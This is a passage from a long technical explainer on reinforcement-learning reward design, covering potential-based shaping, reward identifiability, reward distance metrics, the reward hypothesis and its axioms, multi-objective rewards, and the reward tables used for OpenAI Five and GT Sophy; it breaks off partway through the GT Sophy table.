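If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to 0. If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first term is 0. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore lowers the value of a state by Φ(s) under every policy and leaves the order of the policies unchanged. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

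In the corridor, let Φ be 2 at cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. Entering cell 3 now adds 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 2. A round trip from cell 4 to cell 3 and back adds 1.8 − 0.9 · 2 = 0, because the second step is discounted. An agent that starts in cell 3 gets a discounted total of −2 from the shaping, whether it shuttles between cells 3 and 4 forever or walks straight to cell 5.

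For shaping to leave behaviour the same, the potential of a final state has to be 0, and this includes any state in which a time limit cuts the episode short. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1, even though its original reward is lower. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem to the states just before the end.

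The same condition explains why constant shifts can do harm. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In an episodic task, this gives the final state a nonzero potential. Setting that potential to 0 produces the last-step reward of c/(1 − γ) described above.

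Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any shaping reward on transitions without this form changes the best policy in some environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this doesn't mean all other bonuses do harm. In the corridor, a bonus of 1.8 for entering cell 3 doesn't have the potential form, yet it changes no moves. But to be sure of that, the designer has to know the discount factor and the reward in cell 5, which isn't necessary with a potential.

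Later work expanded the set of safe changes. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential may change during training, provided the program uses the current version to score the state the agent leaves and the updated version to score the state it reaches next. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving the potential while the agent learns. Grant Forbes and colleagues dropped the potential form and let a program add bonuses based on the agent's history, as long as it subtracts them all by the end of the episode.

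Despite these guarantees, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack them, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*.

### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a potential can also be understood as a change to an agent's initial value estimates. It compares two Q-learning agents with the same learning rate. One gets shaping rewards, while the other gets none but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. If both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts at every step.

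In the corridor, let Φ again be 2 at cell 3, and let the first agent's estimates start at 0. The second agent's estimates start at 2 for both moves from cell 3 and at 0 elsewhere. When the agents move from cell 2 to cell 3, the first gets a shaping reward of 1.8, so its error is 1.8. The second gets no reward, but it estimates the value of cell 3 at 2, so its error is 0.9 · 2 = 1.8. When they move on to cell 4, both have an error of −2. The first gets a shaping reward of −2 for leaving cell 3, while the second had estimated the move at 2 but gets no reward and reaches a cell with an estimated value of 0.

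The two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities if their selection rule depends only on the differences between the value estimates for the actions in a state, as ε-greedy and softmax do. The potential is therefore an initial guess about values, which experience gradually corrects. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about good play into the initial value estimates rather than the reward. Wiewiora's proof is for estimates stored in a table, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it carries over to neural networks.

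### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. The changes described so far limit how precisely this can be done, because they leave behaviour the same. An observer who sees the agent go right from every cell cannot tell whether the reward for cell 5 is 10 or 1,000, or whether someone has added a potential to cell 3.

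Many reward changes besides scaling and potential-based shaping also preserve the optimal policy. We can choose any values for the three middle cells, such as 1 each, and set the rewards so that moving right achieves them. The reward is then 1 for entering cell 5, 0.1 for moving right from cell 2 or 3 (since 0.1 + 0.9 · 1 = 1), and 0 for every move left. Going right is still the only optimal policy, although no combination of scaling and shaping turns the original rewards into these.

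The difference shows when the environment changes. If someone walls off cell 5, an agent with the original rewards heads for the 2 in cell 1, while an agent with the invented rewards shuttles among the middle cells, collecting 0.1 for each step to the right. A reward inferred from behaviour can therefore fit all of an agent's past behaviour and still give wrong predictions about a new situation.

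In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. They found that even unlimited data often leave more than one possible reward, so the reward is only partially identifiable. They also extended the 1999 theorem by describing all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

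An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward function than one that always acts optimally. Suppose it picks moves by applying softmax to their optimal values. In cell 3, these are 9 for right and 7.29 for left, so it goes right about 85% of the time. An observer who knows this rule can calculate the difference of 1.71 between the two values from that percentage. The observer still can't detect the potential, because it lowers both values by the same amount. Nor can they detect a change that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action but keeps the average the same, as with the recycling robot.

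Combining different kinds of data, or watching the same agent in several tasks, can rule out more reward functions, and Skalse and colleagues use their framework to explain why. All of this assumes that some reward function fits the intended behaviour, which is not true of every goal.

### How far apart are two rewards?

Researchers who have learned a reward from data may want to compare it with a known one. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, since equivalent rewards can look very different. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance named EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores scale and potentials. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

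C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. If someone adds a potential to R, the extra terms cancel and C stays the same. The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0 for rewards that differ only by potentials and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites. Computing it doesn't require training a policy. Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct, but the limit can be loose. For the corridor, with every cell equally common as a destination, the formula gives these distances from the original rewards:

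| Change to the original rewards | Distance | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything by 100 | 0 | None |
| Remove the 2 from cell 1 | 0.10 | None |
| Add 1.8 for entering cell 3 | 0.09 | None |
| Add 2 for entering cell 3 | 0.10 | Never finishes |
| Add 2 to every move | 0 | Never finishes |

Two changes with nearly the same distance can have very different consequences. The result in the last row comes from how the comparison handles the ends of episodes. Adding a constant doesn't affect a correlation, so if the comparison covers only moves made before the end, EPIC measures no difference when a constant bonus is added.

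The result also depends on which transitions the comparison includes. The random draws can include impossible ones, such as a jump from cell 2 to cell 5, whose rewards don't affect behaviour. In 2023 Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed STARC metrics, a family of distances that take the environment's transitions into account. A small STARC distance guarantees that the worst-case loss is small, and a large one guarantees that it is large.

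### Same best policy, different learning speed

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy but differ greatly in how quickly an agent finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) stresses that the potential-based shaping theorem concerns only the optimal policy, and that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

In theory, the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. In the corridor, the middle cells would have potentials of 8.1, 9 and 10. The shaped reward for going right is then 0 from every cell, while going left gives −6.1, −1.71 and −1.9, so an agent that considered only the next reward would always choose correctly.

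Even this potential can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko used it for Q-learning on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent soon found a good route when its initial estimates were 0, but it had not settled on one after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1. If the estimates start too high, every move the agent tries looks worse than the untried ones, so it has to try all of them, possibly many times. If they start too low, a poor move can look better than the untried ones, and the agent sticks with it.

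Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava cell. About 5,000 of them produced the intended policy, but Q-learning approached that policy at very different speeds depending on the reward function. One possible reason is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If the gap is small, a small error in the estimated values can make the second-best action look better.

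To test this, they used a chain of 60 cells with the goal at one end and γ = 0.95. A reward of 1 at the goal gave an action gap of about 0.0024, and a penalty of 1 for each step before the goal gave 0.0485. Combining them gave 0.0509. The two reward functions that included the penalty led to faster learning.

The larger gap is probably not the cause. The penalty is equivalent to the goal reward multiplied by 20 plus a constant potential of 20, so its gap is 20 times as large. Scaling alone makes no difference to an ε-greedy Q-learner whose table starts at 0, because all its estimates grow in proportion. Wiewiora's result implies that the potential has the same effect as starting every estimate at 20 with a reward of 20 at the goal. Any move the agent tries then soon looks worse than the moves it hasn't tried, so it explores systematically. With the plain goal reward, all moves look the same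 until the agent reaches the goal by chance.

*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether agents learn badly with low discount factors because the gaps are small, either in absolute terms or relative to the values. It found that neither explains the problem, and concluded instead that agents learn badly because the size of the gap varies widely from state to state.

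Extra rewards along the way don't always speed up learning. When Sowerby and colleagues gave every third cell of the chain a slightly smaller penalty than the others, the agent learned more slowly than it did with only the step penalty and the goal reward. Rewards that rose towards the goal worked better than equal ones.

Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state, chosen to suit the initial estimates and the usual reward per step. They tested this on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, with a penalty of 1 per step. With speed as the potential, the agent learned reliably with only two of the constants they tried, and it did better with the one that offset the step penalty. On a grid with the same penalty, some runs with the recommended constant converged very quickly and others did not converge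 at all. The constant gave all states large negative potentials, so ending an episode anywhere earned a large shaping reward, even when the time limit ended it.

The experiments by Khabibullaev and Dandekar show how much the choice of potential matters. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap separated the agent from the goal, and the agent could see only a small area around it. They compared potentials based on the straight-line distance to the goal and on the length of the shortest safe path, with ten runs each:

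| Extra reward | Success after training | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest path | 93% | 28.9% |
| Bonus for approaching, no charge for retreating | 0% | 7.7% |

The shortest path leads through the gap, while the straight line often points into the lava. The lower success rate with straight-line distance may be due to chance, since the overall learning results did not differ clearly from those without shaping. The extra deaths follow from the rule that final states have a potential of 0. All other states had negative potentials, so stepping into the lava brought an immediate gain. Halfway to the goal, this gain was about 0.5 with the straight-line potential, compared with at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to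 the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this.

The better potential also failed in one setting. In an easier task with a wall in place of the lava and a smaller field of view, all ten agents without shaping learned to reach the goal, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did and moved in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small positive reward this potential gives an agent for standing still was responsible. They shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but two of ten new runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

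## Can every goal be written as a reward function?

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can understand any goal or purpose as the aim of making the expected total of a reward as large as possible. The hypothesis requires every goal to be expressible as a single number that can be added up over time and averaged over possible outcomes. Most goals that are hard to write as reward functions conflict with one of these requirements.

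*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. A squirrel that maximises its food, for example, has to see, remember and plan. This claim is independent of the reward hypothesis, because it concerns which abilities an agent develops by pursuing a reward rather than which goals a reward can describe.

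Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation doesn't explain knowledge, perception, language or social intelligence, and traces the opposing view to the economic model of people as maximisers of gain and to radical behaviourism. Those origins don't refute the view, but a more basic difficulty is that almost any behaviour maximises some reward, so the view explains little unless we can identify the reward independently of the behaviour.

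### Rewarding a policy into place

If a goal is just a single policy, the reward hypothesis is nearly trivial. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give a recipe for any deterministic policy π\* that depends only on the current state:

R(s, a, s′) = +1 if a = π\*(s), −1 otherwise

If the agent can end the episode, the +1 can keep it from finishing, as a large enough bonus for every move did in the corridor. A reward of 0 for the desired action and −1 for any other solves this, because the desired policy then has a return of 0 and any mistake makes the return negative.

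The recipe isn't much use in practice, since the designer must already know the right action in every state. A single policy is also an incomplete description of a goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into a fire from one that never leaves the start. Skalse and Abate (2024) add in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect policies they do find.

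### Sets and orderings of behaviour

Abel and colleagues therefore considered three richer kinds of task. The first is a set of acceptable policies. The reward function should give them all the same expected return from the start state, and every other policy a lower one. The second is an ordering of policies, for example into great, good and terrible ones. The third is an ordering of trajectories, such as a preference for reaching a goal safely within 30 steps, or failing that a nearer goal within 20. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, as all the rewards in the corridor do.

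One of their examples is an agent on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. A smaller version shows what goes wrong. Take two cells, A and B, in a ring, so that a step left or right from either cell leads to the other. The agent starts in A. If r_A and r_B are the rewards for the moves it chooses in the two cells, its return is

V = (r_A + γr_B) / (1 − γ²)

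The acceptable policies are to go left in both cells or right in both. Together they use each of the four possible rewards once, and so do the two unacceptable policies. Therefore

V(left, left) + V(right, right) = V(left, right) + V(right, left)

If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side of this equation would be larger than the right. No choice of rewards or discount factor can make it larger. Abel and colleagues use the reverse two-state example, in which the agent must choose a different action in each state.

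The ring's four policies form 15 possible sets of acceptable policies, and a reward can express nine of them. It can't express the two sets that consist of a pair of opposite policies, or the four sets that exclude just one policy. Under a looser rule, the acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. A reward can then also express the four sets that exclude one policy, for a total of 13.

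Abel and colleagues ran a similar test on small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, and sampled 200 random sets of policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The share they could express was lower under the strict rule and fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to a few contrived cases, although a random set of policies may not resemble anything a person would want.

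Their algorithm checks whether a task is expressible by writing a policy's return as expected discounted visits times rewards. The successor representation does the same, but here each action in each state has its own count. Requiring one policy to beat another then gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can find the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If that margin is 0, no suitable reward exists. The algorithm only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. Any policy can be turned into an optimal one by a series of improvements in one state at a time, so if a more distant policy beat the acceptable ones, one of these neighbours would too.

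The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as long as rewards can take any value. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, a version of the problem for orderings of policies is NP-hard, so probably no fast method solves every case. Some tasks also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### Five conditions on a goal

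*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from outcomes instead of policies and defines a goal as a preference between prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if it leads to a better prospect at every history length beyond some point.

This definition rules out some of the earlier counterexamples. Suppose both ends of the corridor give a reward of 10, the agent starts in cell 3, and the only acceptable policies are to always go left or always go right. No reward function can exclude a third policy, which goes left from cells 2 and 3 but right from cell 4. An agent following it never reaches cell 4, so its history is the same as if it always went left. For Bowling and colleagues, a preference between two policies that produce the same histories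 isn't a goal.

Researchers have proved that a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Promote justice and mercy, with no view on how they compare |
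| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Take the route that wins on most of speed, safety and cost |
| Independence | Mixing both prospects with the same third one never changes which is better | Earn as much as possible with at most a 10% risk of a crash |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one | Avoid any risk of disaster first, and only then earn money |
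| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two prospects multiplies the strength of the preference by a fixed factor | Always move in the same direction |

Transitivity can fail if an agent prefers whichever route is better on more criteria. For example, three routes might rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for speed, B, C, A for safety and C, A, B for cost. A then beats B on speed and cost, B beats C on speed and safety, and C beats A on safety and cost.

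To test independence, suppose a risky delivery plan earns 10 with a 20% chance of a crash, and a safe plan earns 5 with no risk. The goal in the table favours the safe plan, because the risky one exceeds the crash limit. Now let a coin toss decide whether the chosen plan goes ahead or the vehicle stays in the garage, earning 0 with no risk. The risky plan then has a 10% chance of a crash, which the limit allows, and earns 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for the safe plan. The goal now favours the risky plan, although the coin toss changed both plans in the same way.

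The fifth axiom is easiest to understand in terms of a utility u, a number that measures how good a prospect is. For a step t followed by prospect A or B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. With γ(t) = 1, for instance, tossing a coin between "t, then A" and B alone must be as good as tossing it between "t, then B" and A alone.

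Rewards follow from this almost immediately. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

This is the formula for the return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The goal of always moving in the same direction breaks the axiom, because stepping left is better than stepping right if the first step was left, and worse if the first step was right. The factor γ(t) can't reverse a preference in this way because it is never negative.

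The fifth axiom is needed only because the reward must be Markov. If the reward may depend on the whole past, the first four axioms are enough. The reward for a step is then the utility of the history through that step minus the utility of the history before it. In general, though, computing this reward requires remembering the entire past, which a limited machine may not be able to do.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh split the fifth requirement into a weaker and a stronger axiom. Under the weaker one, memorylessness, the past never changes which future is better. Each step then needs two numbers, a reward and a positive factor that multiplies everything after it. The stronger one, additivity, fixes all these factors at 1, so the utility is the sum of the rewards.

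Suppose one job pays 3 but reduces later income to a tenth, while another pays 2 and leaves later income unchanged. The first job followed by work that pays 10 yields 3 + 1 = 4, while the second followed by work that pays 8 yields 2 + 8 = 10. Memorylessness allows the second plan to rank higher even though the first has higher nominal pay at both steps, but additivity rules this out because the plans would total 13 and 10. Bowling and colleagues accept the example because they let a step multiply later rewards by a factor from 0 to 1, but they exclude a step that doubles them.

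### Goals that depend on the past

If a goal breaks only the fifth axiom, adding memory to the state can fix the problem. In the ring, the agent could remember its previous direction and lose a point whenever it changed direction. Or suppose an agent in the corridor must visit cell 2 before it finishes in cell 5. In cell 3 it should go left before the visit and right afterwards, so the cell alone doesn't determine the correct move.

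A reward machine is a convenient way to supply this memory. It is a diagram of stages, each with its own reward function, and certain events trigger a move from one stage to another. Here it would have two stages, "not yet visited" and "visited", and give a reward of 10 for entering cell 5 only in the second stage. Temporal logic does a similar job with formulas such as "eventually reach cell 2". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines and temporal logic can both express the two-state task that Markov rewards can't. But Markov rewards can express some orderings of policies that temporal logic can't.

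Adding memory enlarges the state space. Recording whether the agent has visited one checkpoint doubles the number of states. Recording this for ten checkpoints that the agent may visit in any order multiplies the number by 1,024, and the agent may have to learn separately what to do in each case.

A risk-averse agent's best choice can also depend on how much reward it has already collected. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a certain 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A common explanation is that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the value of a total is its square root, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average. But if the agent already has 100, the certain option is worth √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble about 10.27, so the gamble is better. Skalse and Abate proved that, in general, no Markov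 reward can replace the return with a curved function of it, such as its square root. If the state includes the running total, however, the designer can reward each increase in the square root of that total.

Adding memory to the state doesn't let a reward function capture every attitude to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it received guarantees a total of 1, which is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. If the state includes the first result, a reward for ending with a total of 1 produces this policy. But the variance penalty also violates independence, because the variance of a mixture isn't the average of the variances.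 The reward can therefore produce the best policy in this example without matching how the designer would rank gambles in general.

Other goals depend on what the agent could have done. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the start. A robot that walks through a door and stays in the next room behaves the same whether or not the door has locked behind it. In a known building, the designer could penalise entering any room with no way back, but would have to rewrite the penalties whenever a lock changed. Skalse and Abate prove that ordinary rewards typically can't express such tasks, and sketch a learning algorithm for them.

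### Several aims at once

An autonomous taxi should be safe, punctual and economical. Designers usually give each aim its own reward, multiply each reward by a weight, and add up the results. Skalse and Abate proved that this is the only way to combine the aims in a single Markov reward. If a rule for combining several rewards ranks policies the same way as a single Markov reward, then some weighted sum of those rewards also gives that ranking.

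Many reasonable rules can't be written as a single reward function. Suppose an agent can earn a point for one of two groups at each step, and the designer wants the smaller of the two totals to be as large as possible, so the agent should divide its effort. A weighted sum of the totals makes the agent serve only one group if the weights are unequal, and makes every division equally good if they are equal. The same theorem excludes rules that count how many targets a policy meets, and rules that maximise one reward once another has reached a threshold.

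In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a reply to Silver and colleagues, Peter Vamplew and colleagues accepted that agents might become intelligent by maximising rewards, but argued that they need several rewards rather than one. According to Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward can encourage unsafe or undesirable behaviour in safety-critical settings. Silver and colleagues had already written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. This is true, but Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that it can represent little else. A defender of the reward hypothesis can still reply, citing Bowling and colleagues, that any goal that a single Markov reward cannot express breaks at least one axiom. The strength of this reply depends on whether that axiom is a requirement of reason or just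 a convenience.

Some goals can't be written as a single reward function because they violate the continuity axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than none. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that a goal that violates continuity but satisfies the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms needs a ranked list of rewards. The agent compares policies on the first reward and uses the next only to break ties. In one of Shakerinava and colleagues' examples, an agent gives up a high reward for a safer path but takes the higher reward when two paths are equally safe.

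Suppose entering cell 5 of the corridor carried a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. An agent that put safety first would always go left for the reward of 2. A single reward function can imitate this with a penalty of 9 million for the disaster. If the risk fell to one in a billion, however, the agent would go right again unless the designer raised the penalty to about 9 billion. No finite penalty works for every level of risk. But an agent that would give up any amount of reward for the slightest gain in safety might never do anything useful.

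A less extreme approach is to use a constraint, so that the agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of another within a limit. The drawback is that the best policy may have to be random. In the delivery example, with a 10% limit on the risk of a crash, the best policy is to toss a coin between the risky plan and the safe one. This gives an average of 7.5, which no deterministic choice can match. Shakerinava and colleagues found that ranked rewards keep many convenient properties of ordinary optimal policies that constrained problems lose.

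Limits on the returns from several rewards can also express tasks that a single reward can't. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the ring, two rewards are enough. One is +1 for going left in cell A and −1/γ for going left in cell B, and the other is its negative. The policies that always move in the same direction have a return of 0 on both rewards, while each of the others has a negative return on one. Requiring both returns to be at least 0 therefore leaves only the intended policies.

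Designers can also maximise a curved function of the separate returns, such as the sum of their square roots, which favours balance between them. This is harder to learn from samples because noise in the estimated returns biases the result. If two noisy estimates of a return are 0 and 4, their average is 2, but their square roots average 1, which is less than √2. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents policy gradient methods that overcome this bias. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples they need grows as 1/ε² for an error of ε, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

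### Incomparable aims and newer proposals

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward hypothesis as the third dogma and object in particular to completeness, the assumption that any two aims can be compared. Happiness and justice may not be comparable, and it isn't clear how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale.

Incomparable options seem to differ from ties, though a designer can treat them as ties because an agent has to act. If a just option and a merciful one were exactly tied, making the second slightly more merciful would make it the better choice, but often such a change doesn't decide between them.

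*Three Dogmas* also objects to independence, citing the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence requires the same choice in both cases. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by separating the statement of a goal from the behaviour of those who pursue it. This answers the objection if the choices are mistakes, but not if people would stand by them after reflection. *Three Dogmas* doesn't reject reward, and asks only that researchers recognise what the axioms exclude and consider other ways to describe goals.

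*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the five axioms as an account of what rewards can express. It argues that evolution involves a different kind of goal-directedness, with a terminal goal across generations and instrumental goals, such as keeping the right temperature, within a lifetime. It also argues that the terminal and instrumental goals each challenge the reward hypothesis, for different reasons.

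If aims are incomparable, a system can offer a person several policies to choose from. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward model for each objective from people's feedback and trains a set of policies with different trade-offs. The person may find choosing a policy no easier than choosing weights for the objectives.

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and proposes eliminating the reward function, arguing that reward maximisation makes an agent's plans hard to interpret. It replaces the usual Bellman equations with feasibility equations that describe where and when a plan will end. Plans described this way are easier to join together.

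Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as one of many languages for expressing goals. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own, because its meaning depends on the preferences between policies that the whole reward function produces. Languages can differ in which preferences they can express and in how easy they are to work with. For example, one rat may want a big cheese and a small blue one, and another the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging their routes may produce a path that misses both small cheeses, whereas combining their goals before planning gives a route to all three. Abel and Ho compare eleven goal languages in this way. Most can express more than a Markov reward, but Markov rewards are especially easy to compute with because an agent can work out their values one step at a time.

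## How do people write reward functions in practice?

Most handcrafted rewards for complicated tasks are weighted sums, like the simulated walker's reward, which combines terms for survival, speed and effort. The designer lists results that seem good or bad, gives each a number, trains an agent, and changes the numbers if the agent behaves badly. Two of the best-documented examples come from video games, where agents trained this way beat top human players.

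### The reward table for Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base, known as the Ancient. Each player controls one character, or hero. OpenAI Five, a set of five cooperating agents, beat the world champions in April 2019. The first of those games lasted 38 minutes, and at 7.5 decisions per second each agent made about 17,000 decisions in it. With a reward only for winning, it would be hard to work out which of them mattered. The developers therefore also rewarded results that human players generally consider good. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the full list:

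| Result | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a tower, from the outermost tier to the innermost | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine or a barracks | 2.25 or 6 | Team |
| Change in the Ancient's health, as a fraction | 5 | Team |
| Unlocking the strongest computer-controlled troops | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a dead hero | 5 | Team |
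| Death of the courier that carries items | −2 | Team |
| Death of the hero | −1 | Hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | Hero |
| Each unit of gold spent without using the courier | 0.0006 | Hero |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | Hero |
| Change in the hero's health, as a fraction | 2 | Hero |
| Change in the hero's mana (energy for spells), as a fraction | 0.75 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
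| Landing the blow that kills an enemy unit | −0.16 | Hero |
| Killing a unit of one's own side to deny the enemy its gold | 0.15 | Hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | Hero |

Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty because the kill also brings gold and experience, which have their own rewards, and the developers thought the total was too high. They adjusted the reward for the killing blow in the same way, which left a total of about 0.4. A single line of such a table can therefore be misleading, because one event often triggers several lines.

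Losing a given amount of health lowers the reward more when a hero has less left. A hero with a fraction x of its full health has a health score of (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2, which is multiplied by a weight of 2. Falling from 100% to 90% lowers the reward by 0.1, while falling from 10% to 0 lowers it by 0.44, in addition to the penalty for dying. The developers set this formula once and never tuned it.

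Three further rules change the numbers in the table. First, the program subtracts the average reward of the enemy team from each hero's reward, so one team's gain is always the other's loss. Second, it multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play:

ρ ← ρ · 0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so most of the gold and kills come late. Without this rule, training concentrated on the late game and neglected the opening. The third rule, "team spirit", determines how much the heroes share:

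rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team's average, and τ runs from 0 to 1. If one hero picks up 100 gold and the others do nothing, that hero gets a reward of 0.6 at τ = 0, and all five get 0.12 at τ = 1. The developers ultimately wanted τ = 1, since only the team's success matters. But early in training, lower values of τ gave each hero a clearer signal about its own fighting skills.

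With full sharing, a win is worth about 4,200 gold at the start of a game and about 19,300 after 30 minutes. The time rule therefore also makes winning more important relative to everything else as the game goes on.

The developers modelled their reward table loosely on potential-based shaping, but it lacks the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, a hero keeps its reward for gold after spending the gold, whereas under potential-based shaping it would lose that reward. To test how much the table helped, they also ran a small experiment in which only winning or losing affected the reward. They lengthened the agents' effective horizon from 180 seconds to an hour so that the result would count at the beginning of a game. These agents learned much more slowly, but they reached a skill rating of 155. On that scale, random play has 0, a simple scripted program about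 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. The agents played the opening less well, but they did coordinate their fights near the end. The table was therefore not necessary for learning to play, although nobody knows how far the simpler reward would have got with the full training budget.

### Racing without ramming

The second example includes a goal that is much harder to define, good sportsmanship. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe GT Sophy, an agent from Sony AI that races in the driving simulator Gran Turismo. Its reward is a sum of eight terms with hand-tuned weights for each of three tracks. The program computes them ten times per second:

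| Term | Amount before weighting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or 0 when off course | Drive fast |
| Off course | −(seconds off course) · speed² | Prevent corner cutting |
| Wall | −(seconds touching a wall) · speed² | Avoid walls |
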